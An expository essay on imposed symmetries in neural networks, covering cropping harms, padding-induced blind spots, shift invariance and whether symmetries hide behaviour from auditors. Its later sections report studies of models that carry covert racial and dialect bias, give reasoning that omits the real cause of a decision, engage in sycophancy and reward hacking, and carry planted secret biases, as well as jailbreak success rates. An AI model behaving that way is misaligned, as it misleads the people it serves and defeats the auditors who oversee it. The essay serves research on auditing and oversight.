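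Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, attribute this to overlap between classes. A small crop of a car photograph may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". Suppose cropping produces 400 such close-ups from pictures of cars and 300 from pictures of wheels. A network that can't tell them apart will be right most often in training if it answers "car" to all of them, and it may then give the same answer for an ordinary photograph of a wheel.

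This also explains why other researchers failed when they tried turning off cropping for the classes that it harmed. Leaving the pictures of wheels uncropped does not change the 400 misleading pictures of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car" in this example.

| Cropping during training | Accuracy, all 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 50 harmed classes |
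|---|---|---|
| Crops as small as 8% of the picture | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Crops no smaller than 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The adjustment recovered nearly half of what the harmed classes had lost to strong cropping and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports another training method that reduced such differences between classes on five data sets.

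Some of the reported harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each picture has one official label, although many show several objects and some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the analysis with revised labels that accept any reasonable answer. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points. Strong cropping had seemed to reduce accuracy on barn spiders from 63% to 47%, but it gave the best result for that class when the revised labels were used.

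The rest of the harm is real. In the classes harmed most, about 53% of the confusions were between similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between nearly identical classes. The remaining 10% were between classes unrelated in meaning, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

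Classes vary widely in how much cropping they tolerate. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, trained networks on small grayscale pictures of clothing. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when cropping removed 36% of the width and height. Accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when cropping removed 10%, and was close to zero at 43%. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that pictures within an ImageNet class differ from one another in ways specific to that class, but designers usually apply the same augmentation to all classes.

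Researchers could find these harms because every test picture had a class label, which let them calculate accuracy for each class. The same breakdown could easily miss harm to a group that cuts across classes, such as left-handed people in photographs of guitars, watches and tools.

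## Can a network be asymmetric although its design says otherwise?

A detector built from convolutional layers can find an object in one position and miss it in another. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so the detector should work equally well anywhere in a picture, but *MIND THE PAD* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic-light detector that did not. It gave a small but visible light a high score in one frame filmed from a moving car, then missed the same light completely in the next frame, although the main difference was a slight vertical shift.

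The imposed symmetry suited this task, since a traffic light is still a traffic light when it appears higher in the picture. But the trained network didn't have this symmetry, even though its design seemed to guarantee it.

### Tracing the missed light

To find small objects, the detector scores 45 × 80 positions as "traffic light" or "background", using 512 maps from one of its later convolutional layers. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged these maps over all test images and found lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

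If a network is given a blank picture, in which every pixel is zero, any pattern in its output must come from the network itself. Shifting a blank picture doesn't change it, so an equivariant network's output must also stay the same under every shift, which means it must be uniform. When the detector was given a blank picture, its first-layer maps were uniform, but its second-layer maps had different values along a border one pixel wide. In deeper layers, this border thickened and spread inwards as lines. As a result, a band near the top of the picture got higher scores for "background" and lower ones for "traffic light".

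To check that the band mattered, the researchers made a series of pictures, each with one traffic light in a different place, and mapped the detector's score by position. The detector failed exactly where the light lay in the band. In a real scene with a clearly visible light there, the score was 7%, far below the detection cutoff. Moving the picture up or down made the light detectable again.

An average score over the test set would have combined the results for lights in the band with those for all the others. The researchers looked for the fault only because they couldn't explain the missed light.

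### How zeros at the edge reach the interior

A filter centered on a pixel at the edge extends beyond the picture. Most convolutional networks fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called zero padding. The table shows how a row of seven ones changes if each layer replaces every number with the sum of itself and its two neighbors.

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
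| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input is the same everywhere, but after three layers the padding has affected every value except the middle one. Later layers can therefore compute how far a position is from the edge. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) describes the same effect in image generators, where zero padding restores some information about each pixel's location.

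In this example the two ends still match, but in the traffic-light detector the left border differed from the other three. Alsallakh and colleagues relate this difference to uneven padding.

### Why 225 pixels can be better than 224

Convolutional networks usually shrink their maps several times, a step called downsampling. One way to do this is to move the filter two pixels at a time. Suppose the filter covers three pixels and the padding adds one zero at each end. A row of four pixels becomes

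0, a, b, c, d, 0

The filter covers (0, a, b) and then (b, c, d). Another step would take it past the end, so it never reaches the zero on the right. With five pixels, it covers (0, a, b), (b, c, d) and (d, e, 0), and uses both zeros.

In general, the filter uses both zeros only if the input length h and the output length h′ satisfy h = 2h′ − 1, or

h − 1 = 2(h′ − 1)

Each downsampling layer must therefore reduce a side length of 2k + 1 to k + 1, where k is a whole number. With five such layers, the original side length must be 32a + 1, where a is also a whole number.

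ImageNet pictures are usually 224 pixels on a side, and the five layers reduce that length to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7. Each layer receives an even length, so it uses the zeros at the top and left but not those at the bottom and right. If the side is 225 pixels, the lengths are 225, 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8. Each layer then receives an odd length and uses the zeros on all four sides equally.

Training on 224-pixel pictures exposes the filters to more zeros at the top and left than at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filter near some downsampling layers had become clearly lopsided. They retrained the networks on 225-pixel pictures, adding a constant row and column with no new information about the scene. The filters became much more symmetric, and accuracy rose in all five networks.

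| Network | Accuracy at 224 pixels | Accuracy at 225 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

The gains are small, and with only one result for each network at each size, any single gain could be due to chance. But if size made no difference, all five networks would improve only about once in 32 tries.

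The best input size depends on the architecture. VGG networks downsample with two-pixel windows and no padding, so they need a side length divisible by 32, such as 224.

The same arithmetic can break rotational symmetry. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (*Using and Abusing Equivariance*, 2023) built a network designed to be invariant to quarter-turns and trained it to tell a picture from its rotated copy, which no invariant network can do. It succeeded perfectly with a 32-by-32 picture, but the same architecture couldn't do it with a 33-by-33 one.

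Networks also learned to use this gap without being trained to. In a rotation-equivariant ResNet trained on ordinary ImageNet classification, the equivariance error in the last stage rose during training. The final-layer error also rose on microscope images of tissue, which have no natural upright position. Networks with the gap did significantly worse on orientations missing from their training data, but they matched or beat exactly equivariant networks on common benchmarks. A designer who chose between them by benchmark score could easily pick a network that isn't exactly equivariant.

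### Replacing the zeros

Symmetric padding fills the border with a mirror image of the nearest pixels. A row of ones then gets more ones at its ends, so the summing filter gives 3 everywhere. When Alsallakh and colleagues switched the traffic-light detector to symmetric padding, it could detect lights in the former blind band. This is good evidence that the zero padding had caused the blind band.

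They then retrained the detector with the new padding. Average precision, which reflects both missed lights and false alarms, rose from 49.58% to 57% under a common standard for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The right and bottom borders remained difficult because the picture size still caused uneven padding. Symmetric padding can also be slower, since zero padding can make training and inference as much as 50% faster than the alternatives.

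Padding doesn't explain every weakness near the edge of a picture. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that one object detector's precision was 15.4 points lower in the outermost zone than in the center, but moving objects towards the center didn't reliably improve detection. They attribute the gap to subtle differences between the objects near the border and those in the middle, so it is more a problem of the data than of the architecture. In the traffic-light case, by contrast, moving the same light was enough to restore detection.

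### Neurons that detect padding

Some neurons specialize in finding the edge of the picture. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) counts them by comparing each neuron's activations along the four borders with its activations in the interior. A neuron that detects ordinary edges will also respond where the picture meets the zero padding, so the paper makes a second comparison with only the highest or lowest interior activations. It counts a neuron only if its border activations stand out in both comparisons.

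This method found 81 padding-aware neurons in ResNet-50 (2.0% of the filters examined), 138 in MobileNetV3 (2.7%) and 58 in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1 (1.7%). Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that such neurons make up at least 1.5% to 3% of the convolutional filters in deep networks. The true share could be higher, because the method is not designed to find neurons that get information about the border from earlier layers. The count also depends on the threshold, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the number in ResNet-50 from 81 to 193.

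To test whether the network uses these 81 neurons, the researchers replaced the zero padding, for them only, with padding that reflects the picture. The total probability that ResNet-50 gave to "cheetah" across the test pictures rose by 10%, and the total for "drum" fell by 9%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect on most classes.

The effect on final answers was much smaller. Among the 5,000 pictures whose outputs changed most, only 67 received a different label. But Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that a single row or column of zeros inside a picture will also activate these neurons, with unpredictable results.

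### When a shift of one pixel changes the answer

Downsampling can also break shift symmetry far from any edge, through the aliasing described earlier. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a simple example with max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each window:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 → 0, 1, 0, 1

Shifting the row by one place, with the first number moving to the end, gives

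0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 → 1, 1, 1, 1

If a later layer adds up the results, the total is 2 in one case and 4 in the other. Zhang instead takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and only then discards every second number. The two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which both add up to 3. With the strongest blur, ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet picture the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy also rose slightly, which Zhang had not expected.

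Blurring is an incomplete remedy because later nonlinear steps can bring the difference back. Subtracting 0.8 from each number and applying ReLU turns the first output into (0, 0.2, 0, 0.2) and the second into all zeros. Azulay and Weiss (2018) use a similar example in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* to show that blurring alone does not guarantee shift invariance in a nonlinear network.

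In some tests, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label for up to 30% of pictures. Training on random crops had taught the networks to ignore shifts mainly in pictures that resembled the training data, such as centered close-ups of dogs. The label almost never changed for those pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. A small network with no downsampling was exactly invariant to shifts, but leaving out downsampling takes too much computation for large pictures.

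Later designs came closer to exact shift invariance. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a method that uses the picture's content to choose which pixels to keep when downsampling. This is a form of canonicalization, so ties and jumps are again a concern. The method is exact for shifts by whole pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) extended the guarantee to fractions of a pixel by changing the nonlinear layers as well as the downsampling.

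Both guarantees assume cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. When a real camera turns, a new strip of the scene enters instead. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested networks on this kind of shift by using the networks' activations to find the most similar picture in a collection of 1,300. They counted how often at least one one-pixel shift changed the picture found, and how often one changed the label.

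| Network | Most similar picture changes | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alias-free convolutional network | 10% | 3% |
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% |
| OpenCLIP | 43% | 15% |

The alias-free network was much more stable than DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large models trained on huge image collections. But its guarantee didn't cover the shifts a camera produces.

Recent designs have nearly solved the cyclic version of the problem. The vision transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) gave the same label after 99.4% of random half-pixel shifts, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary version of similar accuracy, but it took 487 hours to train instead of 69. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) reports 100% consistency on three datasets of small images, but still calls strict, guaranteed shift invariance an open challenge.

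Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness, though their designs don't guarantee shift invariance. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer for 19% of pictures with a 2024 version of GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) measured 17% for a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, and found that larger models were no more robust.

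### One unsuitable part can undo the rest

The architectural faults above all came from assuming that a whole system has the symmetry of one of its operations. Convolution does treat positions alike away from the edges, and group convolution handles rotations correctly if every step covers the image evenly. But a chain of layers is guaranteed to be equivariant only if every layer is, including those that pad, shrink or rescale the feature maps.

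Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026), in *UNet-AF*, measured how much each part of a U-Net affects its equivariance to cyclic shifts. They replaced the parts one after another until the network was almost exactly equivariant, and tested each version on sharpening blurred pictures. They scored equivariance in decibels, where each 10-decibel increase means the average squared equivariance error is ten times smaller.

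| Change, added to all earlier ones | Equivariance score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Different normalization (rescaling of activations) | 38.4 |
| Padding that wraps around | 43.2 |
| Filtered activation function | 43.6 |
| Filtered upsampling (enlarging of maps) | 46.3 |
| Blurred pooling | 81.6 |

Putting back just the zero padding, the ordinary ReLU, the unfiltered upsampling or the max pooling was enough to spoil the result, lowering the finished network's score to between 40 and 46. Pooling was therefore not the main cause, although changing it last reduced the squared error by a factor of more than 3,000. An engineer who fixed only one of these parts would see little improvement and might wrongly conclude that it had been harmless.

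Checking each layer on paper isn't enough either. Scanvic and colleagues also tried a theoretically alias-free activation function, and the score fell to 55.6. They believe the function amplified tiny rounding errors from earlier layers, which would be visible only when the whole network runs.

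## Can an imposed symmetry hide behaviour from auditors?

Alsallakh and colleagues found the traffic-light detector's blind band only because a missed light puzzled them. Convolution is meant to treat all positions alike, so nobody had much reason to try the same light at every height. The same thing could happen with any imposed symmetry. As an argument, the worry runs as follows:

1. A designer declares that some difference between inputs is irrelevant, and imposes a symmetry that ignores it.
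2. Auditors accept the designer's view, or test the system through a pipeline that removes the difference.
3. The system has an unwanted behaviour that depends on the difference, or on something correlated with it.
4. So the auditors never test for the behaviour, and they miss it.

This concealment argument works even if the designer and the auditors are all honest and share an assumption.

### Do auditors inherit the designer's assumptions?

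The opening premise holds for every imposed symmetry, because a designer who imposes one assumes that some difference between inputs doesn't matter, or matters only in a known way. That assumption may be right, as with dogs that face left or right, or wrong, as with mirror-image molecules.

The premise about auditors is less certain. A skeptical auditor might test the declared symmetry first, because the test is easy. The auditor only has to compare the outputs for two versions of an input, and doesn't need to know the right answer.

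Still, there is some evidence that evaluators tend to test only what designers had in mind. Consistency training teaches a language model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods. The papers that introduced the methods had tested only cues that named a wrong answer, and had kept the trained cue in the same position as in training. Gupta and colleagues found weaknesses in two cases those tests did not cover, when the cue named the right answer and when it appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

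A pipeline can block a test regardless of what the auditors believe. Suppose a hiring system deletes applicants' names on arrival and stores only the edited applications. An auditor who receives the stored files can't swap the names or use them to work out how often each group gets an interview. If the auditor submits new applications instead, swapping names will never change the decision, because the system deletes them before deciding. Even a million swaps would therefore reveal little more than the first few.

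The argument's weakest premise is the one about behaviour. If the symmetry is exact, the system's behaviour cannot depend on the difference between inputs that the symmetry treats as the same. The argument therefore has to rely on something correlated with that difference, or on the symmetry being less exact than people think.

### Four things that can happen to an asymmetry

Imposing a symmetry on a system that would otherwise treat two versions of an input differently can have four outcomes.

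| Outcome | Example | Result of swapping the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| The asymmetry becomes impossible | Software deletes names, and nothing else in the application reveals them | No difference, and nothing is wrong |
| The symmetry erases a real difference | A reflection-invariant network predicts the same binding strength for both mirror forms of a drug | No difference, but at least one prediction is wrong |
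| The asymmetry moves to another cue | A model that can't see names judges applicants by their dialect | No difference for names, but a difference for dialect |
| The asymmetry sits outside the symmetric component | Zero padding gives a convolutional detector a blind band | A difference, if someone tries the right inputs |

An auditor loses nothing by skipping the swap in the case of the deleted names. The swap wouldn't expose the error about the drug either, because that error is perfectly symmetric. To find it, the auditor has to compare the predictions with measurements. Someone would have to think of a different swap to find the dialect effect.

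The skipped test would have caught only the blind band among these faults. Leela's side-to-move plane makes a similar fault possible, because it gives the network information that the board flip was supposed to remove. A fault of this kind can also occur after the network, for instance if the hiring software restores the names before a manager reads the model's recommendations.

The concealment argument therefore covers two mistakes. In the blind band case, auditors run too few tests because they trust the design. In the drug and dialect cases, they may run the obvious test, get a correct result, and conclude too much from it.

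### Zero for names, ten points for dialect

An invented example shows how an asymmetry can move. A company receives applications from two equally large and equally qualified groups, A and B. Its recruiters can tell the groups apart by applicants' names, and they have invited 30% of group A and 50% of group B to interviews. In group A, 75% of applicants write in a certain dialect, compared with 25% in group B, but dialect did not affect the recruiters' decisions.

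The company trains a model to imitate its recruiters, but deletes all names first. Assume that the model learns the average interview rate for each kind of letter exactly. Three quarters of the letters in dialect come from group A, so the model invites

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 35%

of their writers. Only a quarter of the letters in standard English come from group A, so for those the rate is

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 50% = 45%

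| Comparison | Recruiters | Model without names |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name changes | 20 points | 0 points |
| Only the dialect changes | 0 points | 10 points |
| Overall interview rates of groups A and B | 20 points apart | 5 points apart |

Deleting the names shrank the gap between the groups by three quarters, but it created a penalty for dialect that the recruiters had never applied. That penalty also affects members of group B who write in the dialect.

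An auditor who swapped the names on 1,000 letters in standard English would see no decisions change. If the auditor rewrote the same letters in dialect, invitations would fall from 450 to 350.

The orbit of a letter under name swaps is the set of its versions with different names. Invariance forces the model to give the same answer for every letter in an orbit, but it does not limit how much the answers for different orbits can differ. A letter and its dialect version are in different orbits, so a model that is perfectly invariant to names can still score them ten or fifty points apart.

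### What an exact guarantee is worth

Skipping a test whose result is certain lets auditors use the effort elsewhere, so it is not the loss assumed in the concealment argument. Suppose they have 1,000 letters, a list of 50 names and a limit of 50,000 runs. Trying every name on every letter would take all of the runs. If software deletes the names, the auditors can read its code, run a few swaps to check that it works, and use nearly all of the runs to test dialects, colleges, hobbies and other features.

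An exact guarantee also covers inputs that no auditor would have tried. Swapping names in a sample of letters can show that names made no difference for the letters, job and prompt tested. It can't rule out that the model uses names when the job advertisement is unusual, or when a name appears next to a particular school. Deleting the names rules out all these cases, including a trigger that someone planted on purpose. Wu and colleagues' proofs used the same advantage, since symmetry let one pair of inputs represent all the others.

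A guarantee also helps with diagnosis. If the groups still have different interview rates after the names are removed, the auditors know the model isn't reacting to the names and can look for another cause.

This reply is convincing if three conditions hold. First, the guarantee must cover the whole system as it runs. A name that the software deletes from the top of a letter may still appear in an email address. Second, the difference being ignored must be irrelevant to the right answer. Third, auditors must use the saved effort for other tests, which depends more on people and budgets than on networks. A narrower version of the concealment argument remains, because people may see that names have no effect and assume the same of everything names stand for.

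### Gender in word vectors

Most of the evidence on this question comes from language models and their predecessors, where researchers have removed names, edited internal representations or trained for equal treatment. None of the studies below imposed an exact symmetry on a whole system, so they are analogies, some closer than others.

An early case involves word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its projection onto a "gender direction", roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". To remove the bias, they set this projection to zero for every word that isn't inherently about gender, and placed neutral words at equal distances from the two words in pairs such as "he" and "she". By this measure the result is exactly symmetric, because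 swapping the words in a pair makes no difference to a word like "nurse".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the treatment and clustered the 1,000 treated vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the treatment. The match was 85.6% for a second method, which trained new vectors with most of the gender information in one removable number. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 treated vectors and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

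A simplified example shows why. Each word has two numbers, and the first is its projection on the gender direction. "Nurse" is (−2, 3), "receptionist" is (−1, 3) and "captain" is (2, −3). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 3), (0, 3) and (0, −3). This removes the gender direction, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", because the second number was correlated with the first.

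This resembles the invented hiring example because the official measure is zero by construction and a correlated cue remains. But the symmetry applies to one measurement on a table of vectors, not to the output of a network. The classifier's success shows only that the information is available. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a program for screening résumés could pick up that information, but they didn't test one.

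### Names and colleges in hiring prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied decisions by asking language models to screen résumés. They instructed the models not to discriminate and compared versions of each résumé that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open-weight models they tested.

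Adding realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, brought the differences back. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap in favor of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points, averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. For some combinations of model, setting and instruction, the gap reached 15 points. The wording of the task also had effects that were hard to predict. Three leading commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned step by step, then returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

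These models had instructions to treat candidates equally, but nothing in their design enforced it. The results therefore support exact guarantees. Deleting every name would have kept the effect of names at zero in all of these settings, whereas passing a test in one setting poorly predicted how a model would behave in the next.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with moral choices. It examined cases where a model seemed neutral between two options, and pushed the model towards each one. In two sets of tests, the model shifted more easily towards one option than the other in roughly 40% of these cases. In a third set, where neutrality was harder to define, the figure was 8.8%.

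Karvonen and Marks also tested hiring decisions with anonymized résumés, adding membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, so removing names did not remove the difference in treatment. A college can also indicate prestige or region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were inferring race.

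Better evidence comes from an experiment that edited the models' activations. Karvonen and Marks used separate, artificial data to find the direction u that best distinguished activations for Black and white people, and did the same for gender. While the model ran, they replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u has length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' average projections on u are 3 and 1, then b is 2, and every edited activation has a projection of exactly 2. This is a kind of canonicalization inside the network, though it standardizes only one direction at a time.

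The edit reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using names and other explicit signals. This suggests that the college and the name affected the models partly through a shared representation of race. The method doesn't guarantee zero bias, and a small amount sometimes remained. As with the word vectors, after one direction is fixed, the others can still carry correlated information.

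The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its written reasoning mentioned race or gender.

### The same person in another dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment very like the dialect swap in the invented example. The researchers gave 12 language models short texts in African American English or standard American English, including 2,019 tweets paired with translations into the other dialect. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models assigned to various descriptions of the writer.

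When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top five adjectives were all positive, such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". For people who wrote in African American English, the top five were all negative, such as "suspicious" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

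Training with human feedback changed overt stereotypes but not the covert ones triggered by dialect. Raters had scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Between GPT-3, which had no such training, and GPT-3.5, which did, the average score for direct questions rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The score for dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers at the time commonly tested for overt racism but not for the covert kind. This supports the premise that auditors inherit assumptions, since the people who trained the models and those who evaluated them both had overt racism in mind.

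This analogy is looser than the one with word vectors, because human feedback discourages certain outputs and does not impose a symmetry. Translation into a dialect is not a strict symmetry transformation either, because a sentence can have several good translations, and translating it back may not restore the original.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found related patterns in ten newer open-weight models, which they tested on judgments about tenants, neighbors and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. The models judged Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, more favorably than standard American English for tenants, but less favorably as the relationship became closer. The two Nigerian varieties point to the same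 nationality, so a test that only swapped stated nationalities would have missed the contrast between them. Abdullah and Orji measured word probabilities, not decisions. A language model produced the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them.

A test can also understate dialect bias by showing a model one dialect at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of matched tweets shown separately and side by side, and found more bias in the side-by-side ratings.

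But dialect doesn't always appear to lead to worse treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open-weight models refused more requests when users said they were Black. When users instead wrote in African American English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were less sanitized on sensitive topics. An auditor who measured only refusals might have concluded that dialect speakers got better service.

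Cues narrower than a full dialect can also affect a model's decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often when their tone was formal, and 4.8 points more often when they suggested that the applicant was proficient in English. The model rarely gave either as a reason. Deleting names from the applications would have left both effects in place.

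### Can ignoring a difference make things worse?

In the invented example, deleting names reduced the overall gap between the groups. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a case where teaching a model to avoid a bias seemed to strengthen a hidden version of it. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model more helpful and less harmful.

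Alignment reduced the model's biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when the researchers asked it directly whether it agreed with racist associations. They also asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model with no preference would give "black" the negative word half the time. This model did so 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model's rate was 38.5%, so a test based on names would not have detected this bias.

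Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colors, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racism didn't affect its answers. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the activations for the two words with activations from a prompt about race, and the rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. However, the larger model's rate was 93.6% when the prompts said that the words were colors. The pairing task may therefore partly measure associations with the color black rather than with Black people.

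Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding such information. These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. A résumé contains plenty of other information, so the model can make a decision without knowing the applicant's race. In the pairing task, the words "black" and "white" remain in the prompt, and the model may avoid the stereotype because it recognizes their racial meaning.

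### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training is the closest parallel to data augmentation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from a clean prompt and add a cue that should make no difference. This may be a user's opinion about the answer, or a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into helping with a harmful request. Training then pushes the model towards

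f(prompt with cue) = f(clean prompt)

One version of the method trains the model to repeat the answer it gave to the clean prompt. Another trains it to produce similar activations for the words that the two prompts share at the end.

The equation looks like invariance, but adding a cue doesn't generate a symmetry group, since many prompts with different cues lead back to the same clean one. Training also makes the equation hold only approximately, as with augmentation.

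The method can be effective on the cues it targets. Training on clean answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to choose which cues the model should ignore, and that the model may learn to ignore too much.

Gupta and colleagues found signs of this when they trained two small models with four versions of the method. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's suggestion, by about the same amount whether the suggestion was wrong or correct. The right answer doesn't depend on what the user suggests, so the symmetry fits the task. But a suggestion can still be a useful clue, as orientation was for the objects in ModelNet40, and the training removed that clue along with the unwanted influence.

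The effect also depended on the cue's position. Training had always put the cue before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, the two methods that work on a model's internals removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A few attention heads that had carried the cue's influence before training still carried most of its remaining influence. Resetting those heads to their values for the clean prompt corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. In this case, the asymmetry was still in the network after training, and moving the cue was enough to reveal it.

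A symmetry score can also make a network look better than it is. One of the trained models answered D to 54% of the questions that contained no cue, and a model with this habit will seem to resist any cue that names another letter. A model that always answered D would be useless, even though it would be perfectly invariant to cues.

A consistent model can also be consistently bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The version that matches activations lowered the rate of reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, by 55 percentage points on average. It raised the rate of sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer, by 19 points. Africa and Mani point out that the sycophantic models often misbehaved even on clean prompts, so the training copied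 the fault to the prompts with cues. (Across label-generating methods, sycophancy hardly changed on average in Llama models that had already had instruction training.)

The orbit average helps explain this. Training for consistency reduces the asymmetric part of a model's behaviour, which changes with the cue, but doesn't correct the behaviour that remains when all versions of the prompt get the same answer. If that behaviour is bad, a comparison of prompts with and without the cue will look better after training, even though the model has become worse.

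### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole argument that imposed symmetries hide behaviour from auditors, although several of its parts have supporting evidence. To test it, researchers would have to plant an asymmetric behaviour in a model, impose a symmetry, and measure whether auditors find the behaviour.

Some studies include two of the three ingredients (planted behaviours, an imposed symmetry and a search for the behaviours). *AuditBench* planted behaviours and measured how often an automated investigator found them, but imposed no symmetry. Africa and Mani planted behaviours and trained for consistency, but they measured each behaviour with a test made for it, so nobody had to search for the behaviours.

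Arcuschin and colleagues came closest to a realistic search. In their method, a language model reads a sample of applications and proposes features that might influence decisions. The method then adds or removes each feature in hundreds of applications and checks whether the decisions change. When they gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favor or reject certain applicants, the method detected 85% of these biases. It also found biases that earlier studies of the same kind had missed, such as the preference for formal writing.

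The method can only test features that the language model proposes after reading the inputs. If those inputs had already gone through a canonicalizer, they would no longer contain the feature that the designer removed, so they could not prompt the model to propose it. Arcuschin and colleagues did not study this case, but the premise about pipelines could apply to an automated auditor in this way.

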